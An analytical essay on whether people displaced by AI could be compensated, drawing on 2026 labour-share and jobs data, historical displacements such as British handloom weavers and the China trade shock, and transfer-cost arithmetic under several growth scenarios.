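# Compensating people displaced by AI: what would be easier than in past displacements, and what would not

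## What has to be cushioned, and what the comparison with the past asks

In economics, a group is displaced when it loses its place in production because something else does its work better or more cheaply. Machines, imports and new sources of energy have displaced groups of workers many times. Artificial intelligence (AI) could do the same to most of the workforce. Researchers disagree about how many workers AI will displace and, separately, about how people would fare if it displaced them all. Some expect those who lose their wages to lose their political influence soon afterwards. Others think people would fare far better than earlier displaced groups did, because output would be much larger and the displaced would start out with votes, welfare entitlements, legal rights and some property.

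Cushioning means keeping displaced people's living standards from falling. It does not include protecting their influence. A person can live comfortably on an income and still depend on someone else to decide each year whether to pay it.

### How AI could displace workers

Earlier machines mostly did one kind of task. Looms wove and calculators did arithmetic, and the people who had done that work by hand, or their children, moved into jobs that machines could not do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose control of their societies without any AI seizing it, draws on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz to explain why AI may break this pattern. Someone using a calculator still had to know when to multiply, but AI systems increasingly do the calculation and also judge whether it was the right one. If that becomes true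 of nearly all mental work, AI will do the new jobs that growth creates as well as the old ones.

Employers would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human staff may lose out to competitors that don't. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Kulveit and colleagues add that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while AI carries few such costs. People who expect an occupation to disappear soon also stop training for it, which makes replacing human workers even more attractive.

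The end point of this process is full displacement, in which human labour earns almost nothing. People then live on income from property or on transfers, which are state payments that require no work in return.

AI in late 2026 is well short of that, but the best systems work as agents, taking many steps towards a goal with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. AI is further behind in physical work.

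### What labour markets show so far

The usual measure of how much an economy still pays for work is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of property. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the US labour share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the decline from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960.

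Several mistakes can make this look like displacement under way, and one is to mix measures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the official series covers nonfarm businesses, about 76 percent of the economy. It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, and it estimates the labour income of the self-employed by assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives a lower and newer number, 49.6 percent for the third quarter, but that is employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. Treating the two figures as one series would show a drop of three points in three months that never happened. Kulveit and colleagues, using another source, describe the American labour share as stable at around 60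 percent for over a century. That is hard to reconcile with the official series, so the claim of stability is not safe to rely on.

A falling labour share also does not necessarily mean falling pay. Suppose an economy's income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60 to 40 percent. Pay rises by a third, from 60 to 80, while income from property triples, from 40 to 120. Workers can buy more than before, but their income has gone from one and a half times the owners' to two thirds of it. In the United States, pay has been roughly flat. According to the Bureau, hourly compensation after inflation fell 0.1 percent over the year to mid-2026, while output rose 2.5 percent on 0.2 percent more hours of work. The labour share counts income before taxes and transfers, so it does not measure how well a welfare state is making up the difference.

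Most of the decline came before modern AI existed. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost restraint and capital spending, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. But he thinks the share could keep falling and sees no natural stopping point at 50 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-listings site, lists early effects of AI as one of three possible explanations for output growing while hours stayed nearly flat, along with greater efficiency and better allocation of staff. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same as its average rate since 1947.

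Employment is a more direct test. If AI were already pushing large numbers of people out of work, the share of people in their prime working years who have a job should be falling. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reports that this share was 80.7 percent in November 2026, unchanged from October, and that unemployment was at its lowest since January 2025. The same release showed that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the lower unemployment to people leaving the workforce, which on the official count shrank by a million in a year. Berger doubts that the workforce is really shrinking and treats the lost jobs as monthly noise. Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

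Totals like these could hide losses in particular occupations, or among people looking for a first job. But they do rule out anything close to full displacement in the United States so far, which remains a forecast. AI's capabilities have advanced well ahead of its visible effect on employment, and these figures don't show how quickly that gap will close.

### Why influence might follow income

Leverage is the loss a group can impose on others by striking, voting, revolting or withholding something they need. For most people that something is their work, and Kulveit and colleagues build their argument on it. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human labour and thought to run, so they do badly when people do badly. The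 second reason is easy to miss because it has held in every society so far. Even regimes that seized property and committed mass murder relied on people, who therefore kept some influence over them, and such regimes tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs.

Without that reliance, the deliberate controls weaken as well. A strike loses its force when AI can do the strikers' jobs. Consumers without wages have less to spend, so producers have less reason to care what they want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. These losses also reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to shape law and public opinion. Ordinary competition is enough to cause all of this, even if no AI seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous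 but play a shrinking part in economic decisions. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become hard to afford.

### Income, standing and influence

Someone whose work is no longer needed stands to lose three things, and a payment does not repair them equally well.

Income is the simple one. A transfer as large as the old wage buys the same food and housing.

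Standing is how others regard a person, and much of it now comes from having a job and being useful at it. Whether money can restore it probably depends on how people receive the money. Few people look down on pensioners or those who live off shares, but claimants who must prove need every month are often looked down on. So a payment that goes to everyone, or that comes from something the recipient owns, might preserve standing where a means-tested benefit would not. This is a guess based on societies where most adults work, and it may not hold in one where hardly anybody does.

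Influence is the hardest loss to make up with money. Money does buy some influence, since shareholders vote at company meetings, spending affects what companies produce, and donations pay for campaigns. But a worker who walks out costs the employer money, whereas a person who refuses a transfer saves the payer money. Influence, unlike comfort, also depends on how much a person has relative to others. In the example of the doubled economy, workers ended up a third richer but had a smaller share of the total with which to bid for land, companies or politicians' attention.

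This is why the two camps can argue without addressing each other's claims. Evidence that displaced people would live well bears on the first loss, but it bears on the third only if living well also gives them a say over whether they continue to live well.

### The case that this displacement would be easier

Matthew Barnett made the optimistic case in January 2025, in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As economies grew, he argued, groups such as the aristocracy during the industrial revolution often lost relative power without their members becoming worse off, because total wealth increased. People in an AI-run economy could likewise go on owning land, businesses and investments and trade with those, much as retired people now live without wages. He also argued that every individual is already far weaker than everyone else combined, and the law still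 protects individuals from physical harm. Barnett's wider point is ethical, that AI systems might have interests that deserve weight too, but his economic argument doesn't depend on it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to the paper, makes an accounting argument. If AI systems earn no wages, then all income comes from capital, and people own the capital. If AI systems do earn wages, those wages may fall to the bare cost of running them, because it is easy to make more of them. If wages don't fall that far, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. The notes also point out that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with AI's help.

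Compensation should also be easier this time because citizens of rich democracies have the vote and a state pension to look forward to, which most of the handloom weavers displaced by power looms lacked. Welfare systems already exist, with offices, records and a legal duty to pay. And if AI multiplied output per person several times over, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take a far smaller share of output than it would now.

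The accounting argument answers the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its wealth, but it gives much less reason to think the typical displaced worker would be provided for. The notes concede that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to draw significant income from it, and they expect economic power to become heavily concentrated. A person with neither a wage nor shares gets nothing from the shareholders being human, unless the shareholders or the state decide to pay. Ian Turner, answering Barnett in the same discussion, doubted that even the owners were safe, because if AI systems earned better returns on their capital than people did on theirs, the systems would eventually own nearly all capital. Turner also asked how human law would bind systems far more capable than the people who wrote it.

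Retired people are also an imperfect comparison, because they live on savings from past wages and on taxes from workers, who pay partly because they expect to retire one day. Under full displacement, there would be no workers to pay those taxes.

That points to a general difficulty with the historical comparison. Earlier displaced groups were mostly minorities in economies that still needed nearly everybody else. Their children could find other work, and workers who stayed employed could use their leverage to help those who had lost their jobs. Full displacement would remove both the other work and these allies, so the people affected might have more wealth around them than any earlier group but less bargaining power on their side. The comparison also sets a low bar, since people displaced by AI could do better than ruined weavers did and still do badly.

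### Three questions for any displaced group

The advantages that optimists list serve different purposes, and asking the same three questions about every displacement, past or future, helps to sort them.

Abundance bears on whether society can afford the support. That depends on how large a share of output would have to move to the displaced, and on whether a government can tax the income it needs. Income is easier to tax if it is rent, which in economics means any income above what is needed to bring a resource into use, not just what a tenant pays. If an owner would be willing to let a plot of land for 100 a month and receives 1,000, then 900 of that is rent, and in principle a government could take the 900 without the land going out of use. If a large part of AI profits turned out to be rent, paying for support would be much easier than if taxing those profits stopped companies from building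 more data centres.

Compensation depends on whether those who control the money are willing to grant it. Votes, existing welfare systems, and whatever leverage the displaced still have all affect that willingness. A society can fail to do things it could easily afford. A small sacrifice is easier to win than a large one, but someone still has to want to make it or be under pressure to.

Legal rights and ownership are useful mainly for making compensation last, because they are meant to hold after the bargaining power that won them is gone. A promise made while workers are still needed may come due when they no longer are, and the payer would then have little reason to keep it.

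A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Forecasts of abundance get most of the attention, but they are relevant only to the first. The best available evidence on the other two is what earlier groups received once others no longer needed them, and how long the payments continued.

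## What past displaced groups received

Past displacements can be compared with each other and with a future one on four questions. How large was the surplus, meaning the extra output that the change created and that the winners could have shared? Did the displaced group have the right to vote? Did it have a claim that the law already recognised, such as title to land? Could it still harm the winners' interests?

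Together, these questions cover whether compensation was affordable, whether anyone had to grant it, and whether it was likely to last. Each answer needs a date, because a group can gain the vote or lose its bargaining power within a generation. Most groups received some relief, so the outcome to record is how much of their lost income it replaced and for how long.

### British handloom weavers

Mechanisation at first made Britain's handloom weavers prosperous. Spinning machines spread from the 1770s and produced cheap yarn, which increased the demand for weavers, who could work at home on an inexpensive loom. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts the number of cotton handloom weavers at 108,000 in 1788 and 184,000 in 1806. Then factory owners mechanised weaving too. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. A handloom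 weaver's average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence (one pound) in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Adjusted for prices, weavers' earnings in 1820 were about a quarter of their peak around 1800.

Most handloom weavers stayed in the trade. There were 240,000 in 1820 and still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and many of the new factory jobs went to women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Some weavers refused to give up their independence for factory discipline. Wages in the rest of the economy were roughly flat, so the weavers had no booming industry to move to.

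Power looms can't explain the whole fall in handloom weavers' wages. In 1820 there was one power loom for every 17 handloom weavers, and power looms became much faster than handlooms only later that decade. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept joining while pay fell. The Napoleonic Wars and bad harvests had also hurt living standards generally. Wages undoubtedly collapsed, but the share of the collapse due to machines before 1820 is disputed.

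The surplus was large for its time. Cotton grew from about 1 percent of British output in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–13, and it made up 42 percent of exports by 1814–16. By a rough calculation, restoring the 1806 wage to 240,000 weavers in 1820 would have cost another 141 pence a week for each, or about £7.3 million a year. That is about two fifths of the £18.7 million a year that cotton exports were worth in 1814–16. Full compensation would therefore have been a heavy charge, but partial compensation was easily affordable. The choice of baseline also matters, because spinning machines had helped raise wages to their 1806 level.

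Weavers had little power to make anyone compensate them. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and for most of this period the law forbade workers to bargain collectively. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' pay, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. The authorities broke up the meeting by force, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

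Handloom weavers were left mainly with petitioning Parliament. Parliamentary committees turned down requests for a minimum wage in 1808 and 1811. *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, an 1827 report by the Select Committee on Emigration, attributed distress in the manufacturing districts partly to the switch from hand looms to power looms. In May 1834 the MP John Maxwell asked for a select committee on the distressed weavers, who numbered 500,000 according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He had the committee reappointed in March 1835, when he presented a petition from 12,000 weavers in Perth. It recommended a minimum wage, though only 15 of its 67 members voted for that.

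Later in 1835 Maxwell sought permission to introduce a bill, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*. He described a weaver who had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and now earned 5 shillings and sixpence for longer hours. He said other trades pitied the weavers but would not let them in because they feared lower wages. Another member said there were over 112,000 petitioners. The House voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill.

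Figures from such campaigns need checking. Maxwell told the House that the weaver's wage had once bought 281 pounds of flour. According to the committee's report, as Acemoglu and Johnson quote it, a week's wage around 1800 bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes, or 55 of meat. Maxwell's 281 is the average of those four numbers. Purchasing power did collapse, but comparing his figure with a modern flour price would overstate the old wage nearly threefold.

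The bill's opponents had a reasonable economic argument. John Bowring, an MP with many weavers among his constituents, pointed out that a starving weaver would accept nine shillings even if the law required ten. Employers had also moved silk weaving out of Spitalfields, in London, when the law kept wages there higher than elsewhere. A minimum wage does little for workers whose job a machine can do for less, and this one would probably have sped up the switch to power looms.

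But the opponents offered almost nothing in its place. William Gillon challenged the government to grant the weavers £20 million, as Parliament had just done for slave-owners, and nobody took up the idea. Joseph Hume, another opponent, suggested lower taxes and cheaper corn. George Robinson conceded that a minimum wage was absurd, then asked why the House had already set a minimum price for corn, which protected landowners. Bowring himself abstained in deference to pressure from his constituents.

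The weavers got inquiries and parish relief, which Parliament had made harsher in 1834. In 1837, an MP calling for another inquiry described it as a way to relieve "the unrepresented".

### Commoners who lost land rights

Enclosure turned open fields and commons, where villagers had grazed animals and gathered fuel, into private plots. Landowners carried out much of it through several thousand acts of Parliament, most of them passed between about 1750 and 1850. Parliament generally looked for the consent of those who owned most of the land by value, so one large owner could outweigh dozens of cottagers.

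Commissioners then divided the land. Anyone who could prove a legal right to use the common received a plot in exchange, or sometimes money. Families who had used it only by custom usually got nothing. Where the right came with a rented cottage, the plot went to the landlord, not the tenant who kept a cow.

Even a recognised claim could lose much of its value, because new owners had to fence their plots and share the legal costs. Fencing cost more per acre for small plots, and many smallholders sold up. A square one-acre plot needs a tenth as much fencing as a square 100-acre plot but has only a hundredth of the land, so it costs ten times as much per acre to fence.

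Historians disagree about how many labouring families had used the commons, and so about how much those families lost. There is wider agreement that compensation depended more on legal title than on need. This matters for wage earners because they hold no legal title to their jobs. Gillon told the House of Commons that a weaver's labour deserved the same protection as any other property, but the law did not give it that protection. Today a worker may be owed notice or severance pay but has no lasting claim on the income from work that a machine has taken over.

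### American workers and Chinese imports

Unlike the weavers, American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition could vote and had unemployment insurance, disability benefits and a federal programme for people in their position. Their case is therefore a direct test of the claim that modern institutions would cushion displaced people.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports by its initial mix of industries, so a surge in furniture imports counted most in places that made furniture. Imports could also have risen because American demand changed. To keep this from distorting the results, they predicted each area's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries.

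For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age adults with a job fell by about 0.8 percentage points, and by 1.1 points among those who had never been to college. Weekly pay fell by about 0.8 percent among those still working. Economists found no clear sign that people moved away, and jobs outside manufacturing did not make up for the lost ones.

Annual wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by $58 per resident. These figures aren't directly comparable, because residents include children and pensioners. Autor and colleagues also give the rise in transfers as $113 per worker. About 70 of every 100 working-age adults had jobs, so this comes to roughly $79 per working-age adult, or 14 percent of the lost wages. Nearly a third of the increase was medical care, which households couldn't spend on other needs.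 The Social Security and welfare income that households reported rose by only $17 per working-age adult, or 3 percent of the lost wages.

These averages cover everyone in an area, including people who kept their jobs, so they don't show what a typical laid-off worker received. Some received much more than the average. About one in ten of those who lost employment went on disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die.

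The losses also lasted. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that import competition stopped intensifying in 2010 but still held down employment and income per person in the exposed areas in 2019, when a worker who was 45 in 2000 would have been 64.

*You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that Chinese competition eliminated far fewer manufacturing jobs than people commonly believe and may even have added some. It also notes that many experts think cheaper goods were worth more to Americans than the lost jobs. Comparing one area with another could miss such gains, because it cannot detect a benefit that reached every area equally. But a smaller shock would probably have reduced both the lost wages and the extra transfers, leaving the ratio between them much the same. And if the country as a whole gained, it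 had the means to compensate the people who lost out, but mostly didn't. Any net gain was probably modest, since Chinese products made up under 5 percent of American spending on goods in 2007.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress had promised these workers help long before China's exports took off. It created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 on the principle that the government owes something to people who lose out when it opens the country to trade (Hornbeck, 2013, *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy*). The programme offered retraining and income support. To qualify, a group of workers had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether trade had caused their job losses.

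Few people drew on Trade Adjustment Assistance. Autor and colleagues found that its payments averaged $2 per resident in 2007, less than 0.05 percent of all government transfers to individuals. The programme supplied 23 cents of the $58 in extra transfers per $1,000 of imports, while disability insurance, which was not designed for trade, supplied more than $8. Evaluations of the programme conflict. Some found that participants earned less for years than similar jobless workers, partly because they spent that time in training. Others found sizeable gains that later faded.

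On 1 July 2022 the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme lost its authority to accept new groups of workers. The U.S. Department of Labor (2022) put the number affected at nearly 100,000 a year. Workers already receiving benefits kept them, and Congress has continued to fund those payments (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By December 2024, officials had 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers that they could no longer investigate, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination*, a fact sheet on the United Steelworkers union's website. In March 2026 House Democrats introduced a bill to revive the programme, and the latest action listed by LegiScan is its referral to committee (*Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, 2026).

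The timing of past renewals suggests that the programme lapsed because there was no trade deal to pass alongside it. Congress had usually renewed and expanded it together with laws that opened trade further (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Presidents who wanted a trade deal needed votes, and they supported help for displaced workers to win them. The president's special authority to negotiate such deals expired in July 2021, and the Biden administration did not ask Congress to restore it. The programme's supporters could then no longer offer votes for a trade deal in exchange for renewal, and the displaced workers themselves were a small, scattered minority of voters.

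After the lapse, people who had already established an entitlement continued to be paid, but people in the same position who lost their jobs too late to qualify were not. Displacement by AI might take decades, so a programme that protects only current recipients could miss most of the people it was meant for. Requiring claimants to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI would add to the problem, especially for young people who were never hired.

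### Coal miners, whose work was still needed

American coal miners did much better by striking. In 1902 roughly 150,000 miners struck in Pennsylvania, which supplied the hard coal that heated eastern cities. With winter coming, President Theodore Roosevelt pushed the mine owners into arbitration, and the miners won a 10 percent raise and shorter hours. In 1943 about half a million miners struck repeatedly during World War II. The government seized the mines, and the miners eventually won pay for time spent travelling underground, although Congress also passed a law restricting wartime strikes.

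Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, cite the two strikes as cases in which the authorities found new ways to compensate workers, and contrast them with Mexico, where the state answered miners' fears of displacement with repression. However, the American strikers mainly wanted better pay and conditions, and they had bargaining power that a fully displaced group would lack, because the mines could not run without them.

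A displaced group's power to cause disruption can also backfire. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a government acting for the owners of capital can respond to the threat of revolt with payments or force. The payments have to grow as automation spreads, while repression costs a roughly fixed share of output, so the government eventually chooses repression unless the threat is weak or repression is very expensive. This is a theoretical result about a state that already serves the owners, and a single contrast between two countries does little to confirm it.

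### The scorecard and how it can mislead

| Group | Surplus from the change | Vote | Recognised legal claim | Power to impose costs | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers, 1806–1837 | Large | Very few | Parish relief only | Little; troops broke up protests | Inquiries and parish relief |
| Commoners with provable rights | Size disputed | Few | Yes | Little | Land or money, minus fencing and legal costs |
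| Commoners by custom only | Size disputed | Very few | No | Little | Usually nothing |
| US workers hit by Chinese imports, 1990–2007 | Probably modest | Yes | Yes, to general benefits | Little, except when a president needed votes for a trade deal | Transfers worth about 14 percent of lost wages across exposed areas |
| US coal miners, 1902 and 1943 | Not a displacement | Yes, if citizens | No | Great | Better pay, and shorter hours in 1902 |

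A large surplus did not bring generous compensation in these cases. The weavers worked in the fastest-growing industry in Britain and got almost nothing from it. Payment was more closely associated with legal claims and the power to impose costs than with the size of the surplus. The vote and the welfare state helped the American factory workers, who were far safer from destitution than the weavers, but did not replace most of their lost income.

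The table's five rows are too few to establish a rule, and a different selection could change the conclusion. Hand spinners worked in the same industry as the weavers and lost their work to machines a generation earlier. They gave up resisting after riots in 1779 because the growing weaving trade soon absorbed them. Many economists of the day concluded from this that machinery would always do workers little harm. David Ricardo, the most influential of them, told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the demand for labour. He reversed that view in print two years later, probably because of what was happening to the weavers. Considering the weavers without the spinners can lead to the opposite mistake of expecting machinery always to do workers serious harm.

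Surviving records can make past displacements look more or less harmful than they were. Weavers left three large volumes of evidence because they petitioned Parliament for decades, while people who found other work had no reason to. But some of the worst losses fell on people who had no Parliament to petition. Bowring told the Commons that cheap British cloth had ruined the weavers of Dacca, in Bengal, and that many of them had starved. The best way to avoid picking convenient cases is to write down the criteria and list every group that meets them before looking up how each one fared.

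The verdict also depends on which generation is considered. A weaver who turned 20 in 1800 started work near the peak of the trade, saw wages fall by more than half before turning 40, and was in late middle age when wages across the economy began to rise steadily in the 1830s. The change was a disaster for that weaver, but it was part of a transformation that brought grandchildren born around 1850 higher wages and, in time, better conditions and the vote. Lord Dudley Stuart, speaking for the weavers in 1835, said it was no consolation to tell them that lower taxes would relieve their grandchildren.

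Those later gains came through work. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute them to railways, heavy industry and other technologies that created new tasks for people, and to unions and voting rights that gave workers a larger share of the proceeds. Under full displacement, the grandchildren could not recover through work and would need income from another source.

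## Working out what support would cost

Estimating the cost of supporting displaced people is mostly arithmetic. The required transfer is the share of output that must go to displaced people to keep them at a stated standard. It depends on the standard a society picks, how fast output grows and how much people still earn. Much of the disagreement about whether support would be cheap comes from people using different standards, often without naming them.

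### Choosing the standard

The least generous standard in common use is a poverty floor. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate the cost of paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a person living alone. It would be more than $5 trillion a year, which is about a sixth of American output and nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

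Holding people at today's income is more generous, but incomes would probably have kept rising without AI. Matching the income people would have had without AI accounts for that growth. It comes closest to what economists usually mean by compensation, because it leaves people no worse off than if AI had never been developed.

A constant share of output is the most demanding standard. If workers receive 60 percent of income today, they would still receive 60 percent after being displaced, however rich the economy becomes. This standard matters most for people's influence, which depends on relative wealth.

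Governments already mix these standards. In the United States, as Dynan and colleagues explain, a new retiree's Social Security pension depends on the general level of wages, but after that it rises only with prices. Revenue and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes have tended to grow in line with output for decades, even though median personal income after inflation is more than 50 percent higher than it was half a century ago. As voters grew richer, they expected more than the public services of the 1970s. A forecast that assumes displaced people will accept today's living standard in an economy several times as rich therefore probably underestimates the cost.

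### The formula

The calculation is easiest to see for the income people would have had without AI. Labour income is output multiplied by the labour share. Pick a future year and call output in that year Y₀ without AI and Y₁ with AI, and call the matching labour shares s₀ and s₁. Without AI workers would have earned s₀ × Y₀, and with AI they earn s₁ × Y₁. Dividing the gap between the two by Y₁ gives the share of output that has to move:

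**required transfer = s₀ × (Y₀ ÷ Y₁) − s₁**

The transfer needed, as a share of output with AI, is the old labour share times the ratio of output without AI to output with AI, minus the new labour share. If the result is negative, workers as a group earn more with AI and need no transfer.

In September 2026 the economist Alex Tabarrok did this calculation for several scenarios in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Tabarrok assumes that without AI, output per person would grow 2 percent a year and labour would receive 60 percent of output. In one scenario, based on the views of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, growth rises to 10 percent a year for ten years and the labour share falls to 22.9 percent.

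If output today is 100, in ten years it would be 122 without AI, and workers would earn 73 of that. With AI, output would be 259 and workers would earn 59, which is 14 less. Making up the difference would take 5.3 percent of output. Owners of capital could pay this and still have 186, compared with 49 without AI.

In a low-growth case modelled on the views of the economist Daron Acemoglu, output grows 2.1 percent a year, the labour share falls to 56.6 percent and the transfer is 2.7 percent. In a third scenario, AI creates enough new tasks for people that the labour share is 51.4 percent even with output growing 4.1 percent a year. Workers would break even at a share of 49 percent, so they need no transfer.

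These totals are small because the scenarios in which labour loses a large share of output also have fast growth, while those with slow growth have only a small loss. Support becomes expensive when the labour share collapses and growth stays slow. Combining the 22.9 percent labour share with 2.1 percent growth would require a transfer of 36.5 percent of output. Tabarrok agrees that redistribution becomes very difficult if AI cuts labour's share sharply without speeding up growth.

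The cost depends just as much on the standard that support is meant to meet. In the 10 percent growth scenario, workers would earn 59, just under the 60 they earn today, so keeping them at today's income would take only 0.2 percent of output. Restoring their 60 percent share of output would take 37 percent.

### The bill under full displacement

Under full displacement s₁ is zero, and the formula becomes s₀ × (Y₀ ÷ Y₁). In standard economic models of full automation, the labour share does fall towards zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* raises the possibility that it would settle at a very low level, say under 5 percent. That would reduce the cost of support by a few percentage points of output. But the remaining share might consist only of the earnings of a handful of top entertainers, which wouldn't reduce the support everyone else needs.

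The table gives the required transfer as a percentage of output, again starting from a 60 percent labour share and 2 percent growth without AI. The poverty floor goes to everyone, including children and people with property, so its row shows the cost before the government taxes any of it back.

| Standard | 10% growth, after 10 years | after 20 | after 30 | 5% growth, after 10 years | after 20 | after 30 |
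|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of $15,000 per person | 6 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Today's labour income | 23 | 9 | 3 | 37 | 23 | 14 |
| Labour income without AI | 28 | 13 | 6 | 45 | 34 | 25 |
| Constant share of output | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If output grows 10 percent a year, giving displaced people the income they would have had without AI would cost 28 percent of output after ten years and 6 percent after thirty. At 5 percent growth, it would still cost 25 percent after thirty years. Rich countries already spend between 15 and 35 percent of output on public social programs, so transfers on this scale have precedent, but most of that money goes to pensioners and health care and would still be needed there.

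Guaranteeing labour a constant share of output never gets cheaper relative to output, because the payment grows as output does. As a share of output, the required transfer is always the old labour share minus the new one. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) draws a similar contrast. Compensating those who lose from AI requires a tax rate that rises at first, while keeping the split between groups fixed requires one that goes on rising.

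The rows in the table where support costs least also leave recipients with a much smaller share of output than workers have today. After thirty years at 10 percent growth, people on the no-AI standard would have 1.8 times today's labour income but would share only 6 percent of output, compared with the 60 percent that workers share now.

Two choices about the inputs can shift these results by several points. The first is the starting labour share. Using the official American figure of 52.8 percent would lower the bill from 28 percent to 25. That figure may be too low, since Haver Analytics points out that the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't strip out indirect taxes such as customs duties, which go to neither workers nor owners. The second is whether to replace pay before or after tax. Replacing only take-home pay looks cheaper, but someone else would then have to pay the taxes that workers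 now pay towards pensions and schools.

### Could tenfold output pay every adult $150,000?

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) calculate that if US output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult over $150,000 a year. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, and they regard a tenfold rise as a very conservative estimate of what full automation would achieve.

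The payment is plausible as a share of output. Paying all of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $40 trillion. That is roughly 13 percent of ten times today's output, which is a little over $300 trillion. The payments would also be generous, at about twice today's average labour income per adult.

The budget is harder to balance. Federal revenue is now somewhat over $5 trillion a year, so a tenfold increase would bring it to somewhat over $50 trillion. After the payments, $10 trillion to $15 trillion would remain for everything else the federal government does, which costs between $5 trillion and $6 trillion today. Other spending could therefore double or a little more while the economy grew tenfold. If it kept its present share of output instead, it would absorb all the revenue, because the government already borrows heavily to cover what it spends. Much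 of that spending has kept pace with output for decades, so the $150,000 depends on that spending growing more slowly than output in the future. It also depends on revenue keeping up with output after wages, the main thing governments tax, have gone.

The calculation also leaves out when the economy would be rich enough to pay on this scale. Output takes 24 years to grow tenfold at 10 percent a year and 47 years at 5 percent. A worker who loses a job at 40 could be retired, or dead, before the economy is that rich. The calculation is a fair description of what a very rich society could afford, but we can learn little from it about the years in which most people would be losing their jobs.

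### Individual losses inside a stable total

The formula adds up all labour income, so one worker's gain cancels another's loss. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, gives an example of how much this can hide. Its model divides the workforce into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

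Putting those numbers into the formula gives 60 ÷ 1.32 − 45, which is close to zero, so workers as a group have lost almost nothing. But people in cognitive occupations earn 31 percent less in total, because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less. Electricians, construction workers and others outside the group gain nearly as much in total as the cognitive workers lose. Keeping cognitive workers at their no-AI income would cost about 9 percent of output, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues note that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

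An estimate can avoid this error by adding up the shortfalls of the people who lose and leaving out the gains of those who win, unless there is a plan to tax those gains. Even the 9 percent figure probably underestimates individual losses, because the model assumes that everyone in a group earns the same wage and that an office worker who finds a job as an electrician immediately earns an electrician's pay. Dynan and colleagues review evidence that laid-off workers often earn less for years. For instance, a decade after mechanical switches replaced American telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

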